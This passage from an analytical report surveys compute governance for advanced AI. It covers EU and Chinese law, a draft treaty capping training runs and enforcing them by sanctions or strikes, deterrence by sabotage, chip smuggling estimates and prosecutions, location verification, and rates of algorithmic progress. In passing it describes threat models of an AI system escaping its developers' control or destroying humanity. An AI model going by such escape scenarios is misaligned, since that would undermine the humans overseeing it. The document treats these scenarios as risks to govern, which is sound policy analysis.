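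### The European Union and China

The European Union's AI Act regulates finished models. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to notify the European Commission and to assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

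The Commission can use this power against a Californian company without tracing where its technology came from, because the company wants to sell in Europe. But developers may still train models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which duties begin. A developer that withdrew its model from Europe could keep training it and sell it elsewhere. The threat of losing European sales is weakest against a company that mainly wants its best models for its own research.

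China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, is closer to the American system. It provides for licences, a list of controlled items and a list of restricted foreign buyers. Officials can also control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time and retaliate against countries they believe abuse export controls. A company that is refused a licence can ask for an administrative review, whose result is final.

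In October 2025 China also announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. Some goods made abroad would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, and officials would decide case by case on licences for uses in advanced chips. China suspended the measure a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

The Chinese government can often act domestically without a specific statute. Officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 without first passing a law against it, and Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional. Beijing could therefore probably cap domestic compute faster than Washington could. It could also lift the cap quietly, so a foreign government would learn little about China's compliance from its laws.

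## Authority over the whole world and its dangers

One country's laws can hold back a rival, but they can't slow everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted but no one else did, another country's developers would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A country that stops alone therefore gives up its lead and gains little time. It also remains exposed to what others build, because an engineered pathogen or an AI system that has escaped its developers' control would not stay in the country that made it.

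Whether states can stop together depends partly on what their leaders believe. Governments that most want to win the race have a reason to cheat, so only the threat of punishment will keep them to an agreement. If they instead think that superintelligence would probably destroy its maker too, they gain nothing by cheating and mainly need proof that the others have stopped. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want leaders to reach the second view, but they admit that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. Their draft agreement therefore includes both ways to verify that states have stopped and punishments for those that cheat.

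### A council of two

The draft has fifteen articles, many of them modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft treats any unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build one.

An Executive Council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit others later, and every new decision would need the consent of all members. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency its Director-General could change the training limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Countries that joined without a council seat could attend some council meetings by invitation and suggest amendments, but they could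 not vote. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it.

The table shows the limits on training. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s would need, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 7 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | 7 days to 2 years |
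| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with a few exemptions | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 73 days |

The upper limit is one twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4 and one five-hundredth of that used for Grok 4. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above it in mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train them much further. The limit is set low to leave a margin in case training methods improve despite the agreement's ban on research. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and the leading naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

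The developer would have to disclose all its code and training data for any run that needs approval. Inspectors from both countries would be at the data centre, and either side could refuse approval. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either council member could veto them.

Within 120 days, countries would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The council could cap chip production, but production could continue wherever inspectors could track the output. The full moratorium that Barnett and colleagues describe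 would not allow that.

Members could normally buy AI chips from each other. Sales of chipmaking machines between them would need the council's unanimous consent, because a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Countries outside the agreement would normally get neither chips nor machines. They might still rent monitored chips in member countries, but Scher and colleagues would consider banning that too. These controls are meant to encourage countries to join, as well as to keep chips from those that refuse.

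### From sanctions to air strikes

A member that suspected a violation would first ask the accused country to explain itself within five days. The council could then order an inspection, and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would decide on inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would have to rely on permanent monitoring of the other's declared sites and on its own spies to find hidden ones.

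The procedure is too slow for small violations. Take a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4) ≈ 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours

The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint, and the data centre's operator could exceed the limit within that time. Only inspectors or equipment already on the site could prevent this. A training run as large as Grok 4's would take the same data centre almost five months, which would leave time for diplomacy.

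If explanations and inspections failed, members could impose trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These include sabotaging AI projects through cyberattacks, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the attack. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

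Countries that never signed could also face such attacks. A treaty can't normally impose duties on outsiders, and the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would be dangerous enough to justify acting before then. Many governments would still see it as aggression to bomb a data centre in a country that had broken no promise. If the attacker sat on the council, a finding against it would presumably need its consent.

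Military enforcement is also much less credible against the council's own members, which have nuclear weapons. If China broke the agreement, the United States would most likely resume training, which would end the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option that they left out of the draft, in which the two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters.

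The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking machines. Even after leaving, it would face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. North Korea's example shows why the terms are so harsh. It withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, and sanctions did not stop it from building more bombs.

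### Chips in exchange for safety rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a milder bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement. A country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for leading AI developers. Those rules might require a risk assessment before a large training run, protection against theft and independent tests of the finished model. The agreement would begin with a register that gives each chip its own number, then add random audits and records of every change of owner.

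The model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Belfield argues that chips suit such a bargain better than nuclear goods do. Each item on the main nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

This would require far less force than the plan of Scher and colleagues, since a country that refused would lose only its imports. But the threat works only on countries that import chips. The United States controls much of the supply, and China, though short of chips, would rather make its own than let a foreign agency judge its laws. Developers in these two countries train most of the leading models. The agreement would also slow AI only as much as the certified rules did, and Belfield's aim is safe development, not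 a halt. Belfield adds that the case for the agreement would be much weaker if better methods or training across scattered sites reduced the need for large clusters of chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some authors rely on threats instead of an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeded. It would fear that the rival would use the system to dominate everyone, or would lose control of it. The government could begin by secretly corrupting training runs, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none can gain by racing ahead.

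Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. To make it more stable, they want governments to be clear about which projects would provoke an attack and to build data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in one important respect, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, while sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. The saboteur must therefore judge from outside how close the rival is. Acting too late achieves nothing, and acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial product. The saboteur would also face many targets, some in unknown locations, and a developer that lost one data centre could continue elsewhere from copies of its code and weights. Secret sabotage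 is less likely to start a war, but it doesn't deter anyone from starting the next project.

Scher and colleagues' agreement ultimately depends on the same threat. It has the advantage of defining violations in advance and giving the accused a way to prove their innocence, but someone has to run it.

### The argument from concentrated power

The main objection to any worldwide limit concerns whoever enforces it. It has four premises:

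1. Controlling the world's compute takes great coercive power, including power over states that refuse to cooperate.
2. Whoever holds that power can abuse it.
3. The holder could make it permanent, because no rival outside the system would be strong enough to end it.
4. A permanent worldwide tyranny would be a catastrophe on the scale of those that the limit is meant to prevent.

If all four are true, the remedy carries a catastrophic risk of its own, and its supporters have to show that this risk is smaller than the one it removes.

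Abuse could begin with acts short of tyranny. A government that inspects everyone's data centres could steal trade secrets, delay approvals for foreign competitors or cut off a country over an unrelated quarrel. It would also be in the best position to break the rules itself.

The economist Bryan Caplan gave the classic defence of the third premise in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states weakened partly because new leaders lost faith in the system and because people could see that life was better elsewhere. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own. Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of such a regime arising within a thousand years and then lasting at least another thousand, which is not negligible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future technology made mass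 destruction easy, civilisation might survive only with very effective policing and global governance, though he accepted that both could serve a tyrant.

Whether a worldwide limit on AI is worth the added risk of tyranny depends partly on how likely AI is to destroy civilisation. Suppose that chance is 10%, the limit would halve it, and a permanent tyranny would be just as bad. The limit is then worth having if it adds less than five percentage points to the chance of tyranny. If AI has only a 1% chance of destroying civilisation, the limit must add less than half a point. Two people who agree on everything except the danger from AI can therefore disagree about the limit.

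### What the replies leave standing

Supporters reply that the present course concentrates power too. Scher and colleagues expect that a private company will build superintelligence, perhaps with government help. If its makers could control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power. This doesn't refute any of the premises, but it means that doing nothing also carries a risk of tyranny, which the comparison above leaves out. But the reply works only if someone can control superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone soon will. If they are right, the race will probably end in disaster without making anyone a dictator. The reply should therefore carry more weight with people who are more optimistic about control than Scher and colleagues are.

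A second reply, close to Krueger's argument about liberty, is that early controls intrude less than late ones, because inspectors can still concentrate on large sites and leave home computers alone. This is a good answer to the fear of surveillance at home, but the research ban would still require officials to watch people who own no chips. And if training methods kept improving despite the ban, the intrusive controls would arrive anyway, and an authority that could impose them would already exist.

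The reply does much less to address coercion between states, because stopping a determined government takes sanctions or force even if it has only one large data centre.

The last reply is that states can share the authority and limit its duration. Sharing is a strong answer to the fear of permanence, because Caplan's argument is about a single government with no rival, while the council would consist of two armed rivals who can each block the other. It seems more likely to fall apart than to rule forever. But these safeguards also make the agreement fragile, and if it collapses after five years, it may have achieved little.

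Sharing authority also protects only the governments that have a share. If two countries held it, India and Brazil would have to follow rules that those two could write and amend without them. A larger council would help, though every extra veto would make decisions slower. Technology doesn't remove this problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that includes limits built into the hardware and chips that work only with a valid licence. If several governments had to approve each licence, none could run large clusters without the others' consent, but any one of them could shut down everyone else's by refusing approval.

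Time limits are harder to arrange than supporters suggest. Under the draft, the restrictions continue until both council members agree to lift them. A clause that ended them unless members voted to renew would make permanent abuse less likely. But a known end date would also encourage countries to prepare to race as soon as the restrictions ended, for example by stockpiling chips. Such clauses also don't always last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

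These replies don't remove the need for coercion between states, or the danger of abuse for every country without a seat on the council. The weakest part of the objection is the claim that the power would become permanent, as long as the members remain rivals of roughly equal strength. That claim would be much stronger if one member came to dominate the other. Nothing in the replies contradicts the view that a permanent tyranny would be a catastrophe. The objection is therefore a better argument against a single enforcer than against limits as such, and it is a reason to prefer Belfield's bargain to any plan that ends in air strikes.

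### What governments have agreed by December 2026

No government has agreed to a worldwide limit on training or chips. In 2024 all 193 members of the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, a general commitment to cooperate. The UN has since created two bodies to deal with AI, but neither can restrict anything. The General Assembly set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

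The heads of some AI companies have gone further than governments. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Stokel-Walker notes that they did not help work out the details. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) lists competition, geopolitics and the American government's reluctance as the obstacles. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Amodei has since called for a verifiable global pause that includes China, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026).

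Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington later in September. They agreed to hold regular talks on its risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, which some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House also announced that both countries would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term AI. Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*.

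The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than a 2024 understanding between Presidents Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also mentions an agreement on minimum safety guardrails. But Trump opposed global regulation of AI during the same visit, while Xi asked for more coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

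The incident channel could help a future agreement, because governments that want to verify each other's compliance need a way to ask questions quickly. So far it commits neither side to build, train or buy any less. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. A crisis would be a bad time to decide who sits on a council and when its powers expire, since frightened governments tend to grant emergency powers first and discuss their limits later. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft so that leaders would have a text ready, but it sets no end date for the powers.

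## Finding the chips and stopping diversion

Any limit on chips depends on knowing where the chips are. No government has a complete record, and many chips have reached buyers who were not allowed to have them. Diversion usually begins with an apparently lawful sale to a company in a third country that hides the real customer.

### How many chips reach China

In October 2023 CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips would enter China illegally that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Its next estimate, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

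Nobody counted these chips, so Grunewald and Fist estimated their number by modelling two smuggling routes. They broke each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and how many chips each sold in a year, and took a range for each factor from press reports. Multiplying such ranges together produces a much wider one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which builds on this work, assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, which gives a range of about 7,800 to 1.8 million chips.

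Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's AI compute but a third of China's. One of Epoch AI's two methods starts from known allegations, which cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allows for false claims, chips that never arrived and cases nobody noticed. Suppose 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists had found a quarter of all diversion, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the total would be 520,000. If they had found 10%, it would be 1.3 million.

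The other method counts sellers inside China and gives an estimate of about 700,000. Both estimates rely partly on the same press investigations, so they support each other less than they seem to. An estimate of 452,000 by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk isn't independent either, because it extends Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024.

### Recording the sale and checking the buyer

Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build servers, such as Supermicro, which often sell through several layers of distributors. American law doesn't require a record of every later owner. Grunewald and Fist want the Bureau of Industry and Security to require notice of each export, reexport and change of ownership, which they think it could do under existing law. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington research centre,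 proposes certified distributors, approved shipping companies and digital shipping documents that are harder to forge.

Sellers do most of the checking of buyers, at their own expense. They have the staff and the customer data, but the law gives them little reason to check carefully, because a seller that does the minimum and learns of no violation is fairly safe from punishment. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges only for wilful violations. The bureau can fine a company that didn't know about a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

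Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how weak these checks can be. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company became its owner. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, sees this as a warning against leaving enforcement to companies.

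Checks at the border also miss sales inside the United States, where a Chinese-owned firm can buy advanced chips without a licence. CBS News found that some of these firms had leased or resold chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to ANI's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

The November 2026 rule gives officials more of the work by requiring licences for more sales. When Grunewald and Fist described the bureau in 2025, it had few people and little money for this. Its total budget was $191 million, and it had spent $55 million on export enforcement in 2024. They estimate that the profits from three reported smuggling cases exceeded that enforcement budget. The White House had asked for $313 million for the bureau in 2026.

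### Confirming where chips end up

After a sale, the bureau can send an export control officer to check whether the chips are where the buyer said they would be. In mid-2025 it had six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what American officials can investigate inside China.

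Companies also make their own visits. Nvidia's staff found Megaspeed equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips, but Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did.

Visits can also give false reassurance. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Inspectors therefore need to test equipment as well as count it, and to arrive with little warning.

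### Timing a signal

Location verification would let a chip help to prove where it is. The chip holds a secret key. A server at a known location sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is almost 2,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. Passing the message through another computer near the server doesn't help the owner, because the signal still has to travel to the chip and back.

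The method can identify a chip's country or region in many places, but not its building. Every millisecond of delay from network equipment or indirect cables adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply within one millisecond to rule out a location across the border. That requires a server in or very near the city.

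The proof of location also depends on the key staying secret, because someone who extracted it from the chip could respond from a different device. A chip that stops responding may be in China, broken or offline, so somebody still has to investigate. Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip, which could be a Chinese company renting it from abroad.

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of checking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could use timed signals, but periodic audits would also qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections announced in advance let owners move equipment first.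 The objection is sound, given what prosecutors say happened at Supermicro's buyer.

On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican published an annual defence bill that includes new chip-tracking requirements for businesses. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week.

Infeasibility is a weak objection to the tracking requirements. Nvidia's industry association calls them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In December 2025 Nvidia also announced a monitoring tool for customers that could indicate which country a chip is in (Newsroom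 America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026).

Trust is a more serious problem. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden functions for tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that they did, and argued the following month that built-in "kill switches" and back doors would give hackers a way in and damage confidence in American technology. Location verification doesn't need a shutdown function, but it does need regular contact with an outside server and software that the owner can't alter. A foreign bank or army might refuse both. This objection matters more when buyers have good alternatives to American chips.

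### Finding chips sold earlier

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Designers might add location checks to some of them through a software update, but a smuggler has no reason to install it. Barnett points out that smuggled chips may also lack the sales and financial records that investigators normally follow. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so Chinese police won't help the US find them.

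Diverted chips can also be traced through informants, intelligence agencies and the records of people caught for later sales, which can reveal years of earlier deals. Grunewald and Fist recommend paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the American financial regulator does, and making export enforcement a higher priority for intelligence agencies. Power use and satellite images can expose a large cluster, but not a few servers in an ordinary building.

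### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

The Justice Department brought several large cases in 2025 and 2026. Four of them total about $974 million, according to Dennis (2026) in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, though the figures measure slightly different things. The table adds a fifth case.

| Case | Value or size | Outcome by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro staff and associates | $2.5 billion of servers sold to an intermediary; prosecutors say $510 million of them went to China | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large, one newly charged |
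| Earthmade Computer, California | $300 million of servers | Owner arrested |
| Hao Global, Texas | $160 million of chips exported or nearly exported | Owner pleaded guilty |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | $3.89 million in payments | Charges in November 2025; agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s |
| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 chips | Two people charged in August 2025 |

Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Willy Sun, the broker who pleaded guilty in the Supermicro case, will be sentenced in September 2027, more than two years after the shipments began. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro who denies the charges, is due in court in May 2027. Steven Chang, a former Supermicro manager, lives in Taiwan, where American police cannot arrest him. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 in a case involving $390 million of servers, and Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine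 people in August 2026.

The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced the newest charges on 8 December. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, financed purchases for Megaspeed and helped to ship servers to China. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that some allegedly went to customers with ties to the Chinese military. Epoch AI's estimate treats Megaspeed and the Supermicro case as separate sources of diverted chips, but Farrell's *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Megaspeed bought some of its servers through Liaw. If so, the estimate may count some chips twice.

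Five days earlier, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. It was the first time he had acknowledged this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire notes that Huang gave no clear answer.

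The price of smuggled chips roughly indicates how much smugglers fear getting caught. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 these chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be one and a half to two times what server makers charge. Better enforcement should raise the premium on smuggled chips, which officials could track even though they can't count the chips.

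### How many missing chips each aim can bear

Suppose that inspectors can account for 99% of ten million H100s. The missing 1% is 100,000 chips, and if someone gathered them in one place, at 40% utilisation they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days:

10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds

If the stock doubles and inspectors still find 99%, the number of missing chips doubles too. Barnett similarly argues that a large enough hidden stock could defeat a worldwide limit even if governments track almost all other chips. The table shows how many H100s it would take to complete a training run in a year, and what share that is of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

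| Training run | H100s needed for a year | Share of chips sold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the highest limit in Scher and colleagues' draft | 80 | 0.0004% |
| GPT-4 | 1,600 | 0.008% |
| Grok 4 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

A government trying to delay a rival can tolerate far more smuggling. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling added about 50% to the compute China had from legal imports and its own factories. If China's stock of compute grew as fast as the world's, by a factor of 2.6 a year, the smuggled compute would equal about five months of growth. That is a serious loss for a policy meant to buy time, but the policy is still worthwhile if the remaining delay outweighs its downsides. Each smuggled chip that officials intercept adds a little to the delay, even if they miss others.

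A single hidden project can make a worldwide halt fail. The 80 chips in the first row would need only about 110 kilowatts, so their electricity use would be hard to notice. Training a model on them would break the rules, but the model would be less capable than those that already exist. A hidden cluster of tens of thousands of chips is the greater danger. Forty thousand H100s need about 56 megawatts, which is much harder to hide, though a government could put them on a military site and refuse inspections.

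China would help enforce a halt, which it doesn't do for today's controls. Its police could search warehouses that American officers can't enter, and its courts could punish sellers who now break no Chinese law. That would help against private smugglers, but each government would still have to convince the other that it wasn't hiding chips itself.

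## Estimating how long a restriction will last

A restriction on compute weakens over time, even if inspectors find every chip. Export controls weaken as China makes more of its own chips, and even a worldwide limit does so as developers learn to do more with the compute they are allowed.

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and grades how hard each would be to reverse. The table shows nine of them.

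| Development | Effect on a limit | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | The same compute produces a more capable model | Almost impossible |
| New approaches, such as running models for longer | A model needs less training to do the same task | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone releases its weights | A few chips are enough to use it | Almost impossible |
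| Training across distant sites | Many small clusters do the work of a forbidden large one | Difficult |
| Untracked chips | Hidden clusters escape the limit | Difficult |
| Research bans fail | Methods keep improving during a halt | Difficult |
| Owners learn to deceive monitoring equipment | Inspectors can no longer trust declared sites | Reversible |
| States refuse inspections | Rivals stop trusting each other's promises | Reversible |

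Most of the losses that Barnett calls reversible are political. A government that refuses inspectors today may admit them after an accident, but it can't make a widely known training method secret again.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Most estimates of algorithmic progress lie between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Anson Ho, who reviewed them for Epoch AI, warns that they are based on few models, because companies rarely publish their training compute and most tests soon become too easy to be useful for tracking long-term trends.

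Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a factor of 3, but they studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a very large amount of text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests and estimated a factor of 6 with their main method.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the least compute used to reach a given test score has fallen. Across a dozen score levels, the median was a 16-fold fall per year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and a critic called the method unreliable. When Scher excluded two models that the critic suspected of distorting the results, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold.

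Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, instead trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of different years from 2019 to 2025. The compute required fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced it 12-fold and better methods 3.7-fold.

| Estimate | What it measures | Years | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public methods and data, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
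| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training of language models | 2012–2023 | 3 (range 1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scores on many tests | Up to 2025 | 6 (range 2 to 50) |
| Scher, median | Cheapest model to reach each score | 2023–2025 | 16 |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | 2023–2025 | 60 |

The highest figures measure catch-up, meaning how soon developers can match an existing model with less compute. Catch-up is fast because developers can copy methods that work and train on the stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's abilities and needed 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

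Developers who want abilities that no model yet has can't take this shortcut. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest abilities fell up to 8,000-fold over the period it covers. But the most capable models improved mainly because their training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

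Falling prices can also make progress look faster than it is. The price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes much of this drop to cheaper hardware, changes in pricing and extra training that makes models cheaper to run. For openly available models, better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.2.

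Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This estimate includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and to reason. A government that is worried about a model that already exists should plan for the faster catch-up rates. If nobody has trained the dangerous model yet, a figure between 3 and 10 is more reasonable. During a halt the rate might be lower still, because no stronger models would appear for others to copy.

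### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute limits would last longer if better methods helped mainly in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by removing recent inventions from small language models and measuring how much efficiency the models lose. These measurements and estimates from other work together account for less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023.

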